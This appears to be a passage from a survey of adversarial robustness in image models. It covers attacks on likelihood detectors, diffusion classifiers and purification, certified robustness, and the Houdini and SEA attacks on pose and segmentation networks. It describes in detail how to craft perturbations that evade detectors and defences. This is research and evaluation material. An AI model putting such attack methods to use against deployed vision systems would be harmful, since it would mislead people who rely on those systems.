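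log₂ 10 + log₂ 99,999 ≈ 3.3 + 16.6 ≈ 20 bits

(Fetaya and colleagues express this lead in base-10 logarithms, as about 6.) The negative log-likelihood of a cat photograph therefore needs to be only about 20 bits higher with the label "dog" than with the label "cat". It varies by much more than that between photographs, so a wrong label doesn't make an image stand out. When Fetaya and colleagues paired test images with their most probable wrong labels, the likelihoods looked normal. This is a problem for any detector that relies on the joint probability of image and label, as one of the deep Bayes detectors did.

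### Detecting attacks by likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues then tested whether a likelihood threshold could detect attacks. Their MNIST threshold accepted every unaltered test digit, but their strict CIFAR-10 threshold accepted only 78.6% of unaltered test photographs.

The experiments used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find a small change that fools the classifier. The boundary attack needs only the classifier's predicted classes. It starts from an image that the classifier places in a different class from the target image, then moves it towards the target without letting the prediction change to the target's class. Each attack also had a version designed to evade the detector. For the boundary attack, this meant treating "rejected" as an eleventh class and starting from a real image of another class, since the detector would reject random noise immediately.

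The table gives the share of inputs on which each attack both fooled the 84%-accurate model, or its MNIST counterpart, and passed the detector.

| Attack | MNIST, L2 budget of 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 33/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, evading the detector | 14% | 3% |
| Boundary attack, ignoring the detector | 36% | 72% |
| Boundary attack, evading the detector | 0% | 100% |

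The boundary attack fooled the CIFAR-10 model on every image with a very small change, although the model would have looked almost perfectly robust if tested only with gradient attacks. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had not tried the boundary attack on their own classifiers.

The MNIST model withstands attacks on at most 64% of digits, despite the detector-evading attack's 0% success rate. The simpler boundary attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, still got past it on 36% of digits. The detector-evading version fails because it can't find a path to the adversarial examples, although they exist.

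To see why the detector stopped the boundary attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. An equal blend of a "3" and a "7" looks like a faint double exposure, and a good model of digits should assign it a low likelihood. On MNIST, likelihood dropped between the two digits, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the detection threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs, and all 1,179 pairs stayed above the threshold throughout, so the attack could move from one class to another without being detected.

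One plausible reason is that blending two photographs lowers the contrast, and smooth images take fewer bits to encode. It fits earlier work by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, cited by Fetaya and colleagues, which found that likelihood models can give images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images like their training data.

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset to isolate the cause of the different results. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The same pixels still identify the digit, but the model must also account for a complicated background unrelated to the label. It classified 98% of these images correctly, almost as many as on plain MNIST, while its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. As on CIFAR-10, the likelihood did not drop for blends of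 images from different classes.

A likelihood model can classify digits accurately and still fail to detect an image that belongs to no class. The cause seems to be the amount of image detail unrelated to the label, and almost any photograph has a lot of it. The experiment tested blended images, not attacks, so it supports this explanation of the boundary attack's success but does not prove it.

### A near-perfect model that an attacker can fool

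A better image model might not have these faults. Fetaya and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the model is almost exactly right and an attacker can still fool it. It uses points in a space of d dimensions instead of images. Take d = 1,000, with two equally common classes:

- In class 0, 0.01% of points lie inside a ball of radius 1. The rest lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1.
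- In class 1, one point in 100 million lies inside the ball of radius 1. The rest lie between radius 2 and radius 3.
- The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0, it spreads the points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

The model's mistake looks harmless. In 1,000 dimensions volume grows with the 1,000th power of the radius, so the ball of radius 1.1 has 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times the volume of the ball of radius 1. Practically all of that volume is in the thin shell, where 99.99% of class 0 belongs. The usual measure of a model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's. Here it is about

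½ × [0.0001 × ln(0.0001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.9999 × ln 0.9999] ≈ 0.004 nats

A nat is 1.44 bits. The factor of ½ appears because the model is wrong about only one of the two classes. Swapping the true distribution and the model in the formula gives an even smaller divergence, 0.00005 nats. For comparison, the two Glow models above differed by about 184 bits per image.

Inside the ball of radius 1, however, the model is badly wrong. A point there belongs to class 0 with probability 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00000001), or 99.99%. The model spreads the density of class 0 so thinly that it gives class 0 a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.00000001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 4 × 10⁻³⁴.

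Almost half of all inputs are class-0 points in the thin shell, and the model classifies them correctly. An attacker can push any of them into the ball by moving it no more than 0.1. The correct answer is still class 0, but the model now gives class 1 a probability of almost 1. The move also raises the input's likelihood by a factor of about 2.5 × 10³³, so a detector that flags unlikely inputs will miss it.

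Fetaya and colleagues prove that, in high enough dimensions, such cases exist however small the divergence and perturbation must be. A generative classifier that closely matches the true distribution is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to resist attacks or detect them.

The proof doesn't show that real image models must fail. The researchers designed the data so that an attack could reach a rare and badly modelled region from half the inputs, and nobody has shown that photographs are arranged like this. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would miss the attack, but one that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would catch it, while wrongly rejecting one genuine input in 20,000. Li and colleagues had suggested such an upper limit but left it to future work.

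The error in this example is avoidable on the same data. A simple discriminative classifier can assign inputs inside radius 1.5 to class 0 and those outside it to class 1. It is wrong on one input in 200 million, and moving the inputs by 0.1 doesn't change that. On these data, it is far more robust than the nearly perfect generative classifier.

For real images, it is harder to tell whether poor robustness comes from the model or from the data. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier with a given error rate, assuming that a conditional generative model produces the images. The limit depends on how far an image moves when its latent code changes slightly. If the attacker can move an image as far as the largest such movement per unit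 change in the code, no classifier that misclassifies at least 5% of clean images in every class can have a robust accuracy above about 75%.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated the limit for generated images that imitate MNIST and ImageNet, and found it far above what the best robust classifiers achieved on those images. This kind of limit therefore doesn't explain why current classifiers are so weak, but it also doesn't show that anyone can build a classifier that comes close to it.

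### Class models from adversarial training

ABS, deep Bayes and the Glow classifiers did not use adversarial training. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) combined it with a generative classifier on CIFAR-10, using ten networks, one for each class. Network k produces a score d_k(x). Training raises this score on images of class k and lowers it on images of the other nine classes, after an attacker has altered those images to increase the score.

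Yin treats exp(d_k(x)) as proportional to p(x|k). A model that gives only relative probabilities is often called energy-based. Converting these to true probabilities would require summing over all possible images, which is infeasible, so Yin learned one correction per class from data. The corrections raised accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget of 0.5 |
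|---|---|---|
| Yin's generative classifier | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Adversarially trained discriminative classifier of similar size | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The generative classifier's lead grew as the perturbations got larger, but at the standard perturbation budget the lead was only two points. Yin had to use a different attack on each classifier, and both robust accuracies are upper bounds, so stronger attacks could reverse the order.

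In 2020 Yin and co-authors reported 55% robust accuracy for an earlier, similar classifier under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. They then noticed that the original attack raised the highest wrong-class score, which could raise the correct class's score equally and leave the answer unchanged. They instead targeted each wrong class in turn, pushing its score above all the others, and cut robust accuracy to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Yin's 2022 evaluation also attacked each wrong class separately.

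It is also debatable how generative these networks are. Without the perturbations, the ideal score in Yin's training objective is the logarithm of the ratio of p(x|k) to the probability of the image under the other nine classes. A discriminative classifier learns the same score when it separates one class from the rest. The perturbations change the ideal score, and images generated from Yin's networks resembled the training data more closely than those from the discriminative classifier, so the networks probably capture somewhat more of what each class looks like. But both classifiers had adversarial training, which probably accounts for most of their robustness.

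The design also needs a separate network for every class, which is manageable for CIFAR-10 but would mean 1,000 networks for ImageNet. Yin recommends the design for problems with few classes. Newer generative classifiers based on diffusion models use a single network for all classes.

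## Diffusion models used as classifiers

A single diffusion model can score an image under every label, and it classifies photographs much better than the likelihood models that made little use of the label on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) reported that a classifier of this kind was more robust than the best adversarially trained network they compared it with. That result depends on how strong their attacks were, and similar claims for a related defence had already proved wrong.

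### Predicting the noise under each label

To train a diffusion model, developers mix random noise into a photograph and train a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The amount of noise typically varies over 1,000 levels, from a faint grain to pure static. At level t the mixture is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x is the photograph, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. To generate a picture, the model starts from static and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. A conditional diffusion model also receives a label or caption, which helps it tell the noise from the picture.

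Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such a model into a classifier as follows:

1. Choose a noise level and a noise sample, and mix the noise into the image.
2. Run the network once for each candidate label, predicting the noise each time.
3. Record the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and samples, then choose the label with the lowest average error.

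The error stands in for the likelihood, p(x|y), which is infeasible to compute exactly because it sums over every path from static to the image. There is a computable lower bound, however. At each noise level, the bound compares the model's denoising step with the ideal step for someone who already knows the original image. Both steps are Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so the mismatch depends only on the distance between their centres, and that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Adding up the levels gives

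log p(x|y) ≥ C − average of wₜ × ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

where wₜ is a weight for each noise level and C is practically the same for every label. Bayes' rule then turns the errors into probabilities. If the average weighted error is 50 under "cat" and 52 under "dog", and these are the only two labels, "cat" gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

This treats the bound as exact, so a label with a looser bound gets too low a score. Li and colleagues also set every weight to 1 because other weights lowered accuracy, so their score is not strictly a bound.

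The choice of noise sample affects the error far more than the label does. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely between noise samples, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less. The classifier therefore uses the same noise samples for every label. If each label had different noise, even thousands of samples would not distinguish the classes reliably.

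A diffusion classifier needs one network run per label per noise level, or 10,000 runs per image for ten classes and 1,000 levels, while an ordinary classifier needs only one. Li and colleagues saved time by dropping unlikely labels early. On a set of 37 pet breeds, they tried every label 25 times and the best five another 225 times, for a total of 2,050 runs and 18 seconds per image. The image generator Stable Diffusion still took about 1,000 seconds per image on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

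### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues' plain diffusion classifier correctly classified 93.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 35.94% under adversarial attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. On adversarial images, its noise predictions were much worse than those of an ideal diffusion model, which Chen and colleagues calculated would have 100% robust accuracy.

We can infer little from the 100% figure about how a model that has never seen the test images would perform. Chen and colleagues defined the ideal model as the one with the lowest possible error on the training and test images together. Such a model in effect stores the test images with their labels and compares each input with them. A slightly altered test image is still closest to its original, so the model classifies it correctly.

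The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) adds a cleaning step to improve classification with a trained diffusion model. Before classifying an image, RDC adjusts its pixels in five gradient steps that reduce the noise-prediction error without using any label. These steps can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They are meant to move an adversarial image back to a region where the model assigns high likelihood.

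Changing the network's last layer lets it predict the noise for all ten classes in one run. With 1,000 noise levels, this reduces the number of runs per image from 10,005 to 1,005. The measured time fell from 9.86 seconds to 1.43, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary classifier. With normal diffusion training, the modified network generated images as well as the standard one but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a model can generate good images and still make too little use of the label. Training it to copy the standard network's predictions solved the problem.

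The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Both adversarially trained networks learned from diffusion-generated images as well as real ones.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
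| Adversarially trained, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC's lead of 4.8 points under the L-infinity budget amounts to about 24 images. The lead has since nearly disappeared, because the best adversarially trained model on the 2026 leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack. That model is also more accurate than RDC on unaltered images.

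A better argument for RDC is that it did well against all three attacks without training on any of them. Adversarial training against one kind of change gave almost no protection against StAdv, which shifts pixels. Oddly, though, StAdv didn't fool the plain diffusion classifier on any of the 479 images the classifier had labeled correctly, while the L-infinity attack fooled it on most of them. The classifier may tolerate small distortions, or StAdv may not have worked properly on this kind of model.

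Using a diffusion-type model does not guarantee robustness. Chen and colleagues also tested SBGC, an earlier classifier that computes likelihoods from a model closely related to diffusion models. It correctly classified 95.04% of unaltered images but none under any of the three attacks.

### How the claims for diffusion purification fell

RDC's cleaning step resembles diffusion purification, which cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. They reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

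To compute the gradient, an attacker has to work back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. The original evaluation of DiffPure used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the quality of the gradient depends on the solver. Chen and colleagues computed the exact gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest. They averaged it over ten random runs, took larger attack steps, and cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 44.53%. *ADBM* (2024) reports similar figures, from 42% to 49% depending on how much noise the purifier adds.

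Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a test in which the attacker knows exactly which random noise the purifier will use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that robust accuracy drops to 16.8% when the attacker has this knowledge. This attacker is unusually powerful, because a real system can draw fresh noise each time, and researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests. But the result suggests that purifiers mostly hide the directions useful to an attacker and leave much of the perturbation in place.

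Robustness also depends on the number of noising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that robust accuracy was highest with a moderate number. More steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images, while fewer steps made the gradients easier to compute. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the difficulty of computing the attack.

The lowest figure, 0.0% for a version of DiffPure, comes from a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports it for DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the picture looking the same. DiffBreak doesn't keep to an L-infinity or L2 budget, so this figure isn't directly comparable with results measured under those budgets.

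### Doubts about the attacks on RDC

Chen and colleagues could attack the plain diffusion classifier directly with AutoAttack. RDC is harder to attack because its cleaning stage follows a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, and computing them through all five steps took too much memory. They instead used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the cleaning stage normally but computes the gradient as if that stage returned the image unchanged.

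They had some evidence that BPDA was good enough. With only one cleaning step, they could compute the exact gradient, which gave a robust accuracy of 69.53%, compared with 69.92% under BPDA. The gradients also hardly varied between runs, unlike DiffPure's. Finally, they trained the same type of network to classify noisy images with the usual cross-entropy loss, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%, so randomness alone didn't defeat the attacks.

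None of this settles the question for the full version, because the cleaning step, which raises robust accuracy from about 36% to 76%, is the part that the attack only approximates. BPDA's assumption that the image stays the same could be much less accurate after five steps than after one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's weakness against diffusion purifiers to the inaccuracy of this assumption, since the purifiers considerably change even unaltered images. RDC limits the change to 8/255 per pixel value, which should make the approximation better than it is for DiffPure, but nobody has measured how much better.

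Two other results in the RDC paper call for caution. DiffPure scored 53.52% in a comparison that followed RDC's evaluation setup, nine points higher than under the exact-gradient attack. If that comparison used BPDA, as the setup implies, the approximation caused the attack to miss many adversarial examples.

The other result concerns cleaning inputs before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy was 2.34% when each cleaning step averaged the error over all noise levels, and 71.68% when each step used one random noise level. Chen and colleagues argue that the extra randomness smooths the classifier and so removes adversarial examples. They may be right, but measured accuracy would rise in the same way if the randomness only made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

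The RDC paper also reports other attacks on RDC, but these were weaker than BPDA. One tried to match an image's class scores to those of an image from another class. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly above the 89.85% on unaltered images. No outside group appears to have published an attack on the five-step version.

The plain classifier's 36% is probably the more reliable figure, because the attack used exact gradients. It is far above the 0% of an ordinary network and about half of what adversarial training achieves. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) also found partial robustness in a diffusion classifier. A 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.44% to 42.30% and reduced every other model tested to 0%.

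### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness does not depend on the strength of the attack used in testing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that the plain diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, because the classifier averages its denoising errors over random noise. The guarantee is weak because it covers changes with an average Euclidean length of only 0.156. Spread over a whole CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size is less than one brightness level per color value.

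To get a stronger guarantee, they used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and no other class gets more than p_B. No change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. Like Kumar and Goldstein's certificate, this one holds only with high probability.

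The plain classifier expects a clean image, so Chen and colleagues derived a new likelihood bound for images that are already noisy. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the resulting classifier had these certified accuracies:

| L2 budget | New diffusion classifier | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |

The previous best method removed the noise with a diffusion model and then used a discriminative classifier, so the generative classifier has an advantage here. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the generative classifier certified 38.3% of ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 31.5% for the best alternative.

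These certificates don't confirm RDC's 75.67%. They apply to a different classifier. Also, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, and the certified accuracy is already down to 38.2% at a length of only 1.0.

Diffusion classifiers also require an extremely large amount of computation. Certifying one image took 10,000 noisy copies, each classified with up to 1,000 noise levels and ten labels. That is up to 100 million network runs, though the paper gives a figure of a billion. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of noise levels to as few as eight without losing accuracy by using the same noise for every class, as Li and colleagues had done.

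### Natural shifts and shortcuts

Images can also differ from the training data without an attacker, for example because of fog or a new camera. Robustness to these natural shifts is measured by average accuracy on the new images, while adversarial robustness is measured by accuracy under the worst small change to each image, so a classifier that has one does not necessarily have the other.

A common cause of failure under natural shifts is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training photographs of cows include grass, a discriminative classifier can learn to recognise the grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li et al.) proposes that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts because they have to model the whole input, which in this example includes the cow as well as the grass.

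Generative classifiers have reportedly performed significantly better than discriminative classifiers on realistic distribution shifts, without requiring advance knowledge of which shortcuts to avoid. The earlier diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues also handled shifts better than discriminative classifiers trained on the same ImageNet data, and reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Neither finding concerns adversarial examples.

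The extent of such an advantage depends on which shifts researchers test. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to increase a shift gradually, and shows that the loss of accuracy varies with the kind and strength of the shift. The most accurate classifier on one shift may therefore not be the most accurate on another. Generated images are also imperfect tests, because the generator may change more than the intended feature.

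A likelihood check can also miss natural shifts. Chen and colleagues could use their diffusion model's likelihood estimates to distinguish blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 images from normal ones, but had trouble with images containing fog or frost.

### The generative objective or the noise

Unlike ordinary classifiers, diffusion classifiers learn to model images and are trained on noisy images. These differences might explain their robustness, though the cross-entropy network that fell to 0% suggests that noisy inputs alone are not enough. Chen and colleagues think that predicting noise forces a network to learn robust features, but they say they don't fully understand why changing the loss had such a large effect.

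Huang and colleagues studied the same question by training a discriminative classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal features. Its robust accuracy was 64.09%, compared with 63.35% for a classifier trained without features to imitate. When the classifier instead imitated features from the same kind of network trained to classify noisy images, its robust accuracy was 62.62%.

These experiments don't separate the effect of image modelling from that of denoising, because a diffusion model learns to model images by denoising them. Tests with other generative models can separate the two. Huang and colleagues tried features from a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image without added noise, but adversarial training collapsed within a few epochs. The same happened with two other widely used feature extractors. Huang and colleagues suspect that training failed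 because these models don't learn to denoise, although a failed training run doesn't measure robustness.

Denoising may matter less for natural shifts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues found that autoregressive text classifiers, which involve no denoising, also scaled better than discriminative classifiers on shifted data. A more direct test of denoising's role in adversarial robustness would use the same attack budget against an autoregressive image classifier and a diffusion classifier of similar accuracy.

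### Diffusion features in ordinary classifiers

Some researchers keep the diffusion model's features and drop the slow comparison of labels. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to an image, passed it once through a frozen diffusion model, and trained only a small classifier on the resulting features. Without adversarial training, their best version kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

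One version kept 46% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 33.4% under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher. The random noise added to each image probably caused the discrepancy. When Huang and colleagues averaged the attack over that randomness, the 46% fell to 17.3%. They also tested frozen diffusion features with the noise fixed, and found them more robust than ordinary features against small changes but still in need of adversarial training.

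Diffusion models have helped more as a source of training data. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training on real images alone gave 55.27% robust accuracy, and adding 20 million synthetic images gave 67.31% on a similar network. Training the classifier to imitate diffusion features added 2.4 points without synthetic images but only about half a point with them, so most of the gain comes from the extra images. The trained classifier still needs only one network run per image.

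## Semantic segmentation and pose estimation

Segmentation and pose models map a photograph directly to a detailed output, whereas the classifiers in the last two sections inverted a generative model to infer a label. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "road" or "person", and pose estimation locates a person's joints. The attacker perturbs the photograph. Both outputs can be wrong to varying degrees, so an attacker who wants to do the most damage needs a loss that measures the damage and has a useful gradient.

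### Scores without a gradient

Researchers usually score segmentation by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that belong to the class in the prediction, the correct map or both. Suppose a bus covers 10,000 pixels. A model that labels 9,000 of them "bus", along with 2,000 pixels of road, scores 9,000/12,000, or 75%. The average over all classes is the mean IoU (mIoU). Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, is simpler, but a model that gets the large areas right can score well on it even if it misses everything small.

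For pose estimation, the usual score is the percentage of correct joints. A joint counts as correct if its predicted position is within half the head's size of its true position.

Like a classifier's accuracy, these scores give PGD no useful gradient, because most tiny changes to the image don't change them. For example, a predicted joint that moves from 0.9 to 0.7 head sizes from its true position still counts as wrong.

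The obvious substitute is the model's training loss. Pose networks produce a heat map for each joint, scoring how likely the joint is to be at each pixel, and are often trained to minimise the map's squared error. But an attack can greatly increase this error by blurring the map without moving its peak, which marks the predicted joint position.

### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues designed the Houdini loss to stay close to the task loss and still have a gradient. Let y be the correct output, let ŷ be a wrong output that the attacker would like to see, and let m be the model's score for y minus its score for ŷ. The model prefers the wrong output once this margin m falls below zero. That switch is a sudden step, so Houdini replaces it with a probability. Draw a random number γ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and count the margin as having failed if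 m is less than γ. Then

Houdini loss = P(m < γ) × task loss of ŷ

The first factor is 2.3% when the correct output's score is higher by 2, 50% when the scores are equal, and 97.7% when the wrong output's score is higher by 2. Because this factor never exceeds 1, the Houdini loss never exceeds the task loss of ŷ. The Houdini loss approaches that task loss as the wrong output's score rises relative to the correct output's.

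The task loss is now just a number that multiplies a smooth function, so the attacker never has to differentiate it. Raising the model's score for ŷ increases the Houdini loss at the rate

(1/√(2π)) × e^(−m²/2) × task loss of ŷ

and raising the score for y decreases it at the same rate. Ordinary backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the image. An older method, the structured probit loss, is also closely tied to the task loss, but it averages over random changes to the model's weights and needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the model per step. Houdini needs one.

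The formula gives almost no gradient when the model is confident in the correct output. If that output leads by a margin m of 5, the factor e^(−m²/2) is about 0.000004. Cisse and colleagues assume that the margin is small. The factor matters less if the attacker rescales each step to a fixed length, as they did for pose, but with only one margin to attack, rescaling also cancels out the task loss. The task loss then affects the attack mainly through the choice of ŷ. For each joint, they chose the position that the model scored highest among those more than half a head from the correct one, which is the easiest error that the pose metric would count.

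In a test with 3,000 photographs, the Houdini attack reduced the percentage of correctly located joints to zero within about 100 steps on a stacked hourglass network, then among the best pose models. An attack on the squared error had not come close to zero after 300 steps, and its final perturbations were about twice as large as Houdini's. In one example, Houdini reduced the number of correct joints from 13 out of 16 to 0 in 55 steps.

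The wrong poses still looked plausible. The network swapped left and right limbs or combined joints from several people, mistakes that pose models also make without an attacker. Cisse and colleagues could also choose which pose the network predicted, and made it predict a lying pose for a standing person.

Houdini's advantage was smaller for segmentation. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, halving a model's mIoU took perturbations about 30% smaller with Houdini than with the training loss. For targeted attacks run to completion, the two losses needed perturbations of almost the same size. With either loss, the attacker had a lot of control over the output. In one image, a barely visible change made the model output the shape of a minion, a cartoon character, in place of the street. Cisse and colleagues also used Houdini on speech recognisers.

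None of these models had any defence, so the experiments can't show how robust a structured model could be. However, a researcher who attacked the pose network only through its training loss would have overestimated its robustness.

### Attacking every pixel at once

An attack on a segmentation model has to change 100,000 or more labels with one perturbation. A change to the image that pushes one pixel towards the wrong class may push another back towards the right one, so the attack has to prioritise some pixels over others. The usual sum of cross-entropy losses gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified and no longer need changing, because they have the largest gradients.

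Croce and colleagues tried two corrections. One replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, here the model's prediction and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a maximum. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct class, the size of its gradient with respect to that class's score is

½ × p × (1 − p) × ln((1 + p)/p)

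This shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so pixels that are already badly misclassified contribute almost nothing. The other correction, masked cross-entropy, removes every misclassified pixel from the sum and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the model still classifies pixel A correctly, assigning the correct class a probability of 0.9, but the attacker has already changed the prediction for pixel B, where the correct class has a probability of 0.01.

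| Loss | Gradient from A (still right) | Gradient from B (already wrong) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 | 60% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose that brightening one spot in the image lowers the correct class's score at A and raises it at B by the same amount, with all other scores unchanged. Under cross-entropy, brightening has a net effect of 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89 on the loss, so PGD darkens the spot. This pushes B, which was already misclassified, further from the correct class and makes the correct prediction at A more secure. The net effect of brightening is about +0.01 under Jensen–Shannon and +0.10 under the masked loss, so with either loss PGD brightens the spot and lowers the correct class's score at A. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the small positive value under Jensen–Shannon is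 enough to reverse the step.

Each correction has a drawback. The masked loss leaves out pixel B once it is misclassified, so B can drift back to the correct class, re-enter the sum, and have to be flipped again. In the experiments, the masked loss tended to work better with large perturbation budgets and the Jensen–Shannon loss with small ones. Croce and colleagues suggest that a large budget pushes flipped pixels so far over the decision boundary that they rarely return, while a small budget leaves many of them near it.

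Attacking mIoU requires a third loss, because mIoU pools the pixels of all the test images and an attacker can't optimise it one image at a time. The IoU of a class is never higher than the share of that class's pixels that the model classifies correctly, because the two fractions have the same numerator and IoU has the larger denominator. The average of those shares is therefore an upper bound on mIoU. An attacker can lower this bound image by image by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels in its class. If "bus" has 100 times as many pixels as "bird", flipping a bird pixel then counts 100 times as much as flipping a bus pixel.

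Croce and colleagues also found that attacks often got stuck, and that starting with more than the permitted budget helped. Their attack spends its first 90 steps within twice the permitted budget, the next 90 within one and a half times, and the last 120 within the permitted budget. This generally worked better than taking the same number of steps at the permitted budget, with or without restarts. The full test, called SEA, runs this procedure with each of the three losses and keeps the worst result.

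### How much the stronger attacks changed

The table shows the pixel accuracy of the group's own adversarially trained model on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. The model scores 92.7% on unaltered images. CosPGD and SegPGD are earlier attacks designed for segmentation.

| L-infinity budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Masked loss alone | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
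| 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 28.1% |

At 12/255, SegPGD overstates the model's accuracy by 17 points. At 4/255, the budget used in training, all the attacks give accuracies within two points of each other. The comparison favours SEA a little, since it runs three attacks of 300 steps and each of the others runs only one. With the same number of steps as SegPGD, the masked loss alone was already 14 points stronger at 12/255 but effectively no better at 8/255. Croce and colleagues also had to write their own versions of CosPGD and SegPGD, because the papers were published without code.

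Weak attacks overstated the robustness of an earlier defence, DDC-AT (2021), by a larger margin. It had seemed to produce robust segmentation models, but under SEA one of them had 0.2% pixel accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. SegPGD had already reduced that model's accuracy to 3.9%, so most of the correction predates the new losses.

Undefended models do even worse. One scored 93.4% on unaltered PASCAL-VOC images, but 31.1% under attack at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255, which is a change of one brightness level. Producing a whole map of labels doesn't by itself make a network robust, though it does make an effective attack harder to write. Surviving an attack borrowed from classification is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a segmentation model than for a classifier.

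Unlike AutoAttack, SEA doesn't include a gradient-free attack, because Croce and colleagues left the design of a good one for segmentation to later work. A defence that masks its gradients could therefore still look robust under SEA, though they consider this unlikely for models with ordinary adversarial training.

### Starting from a robust classifier

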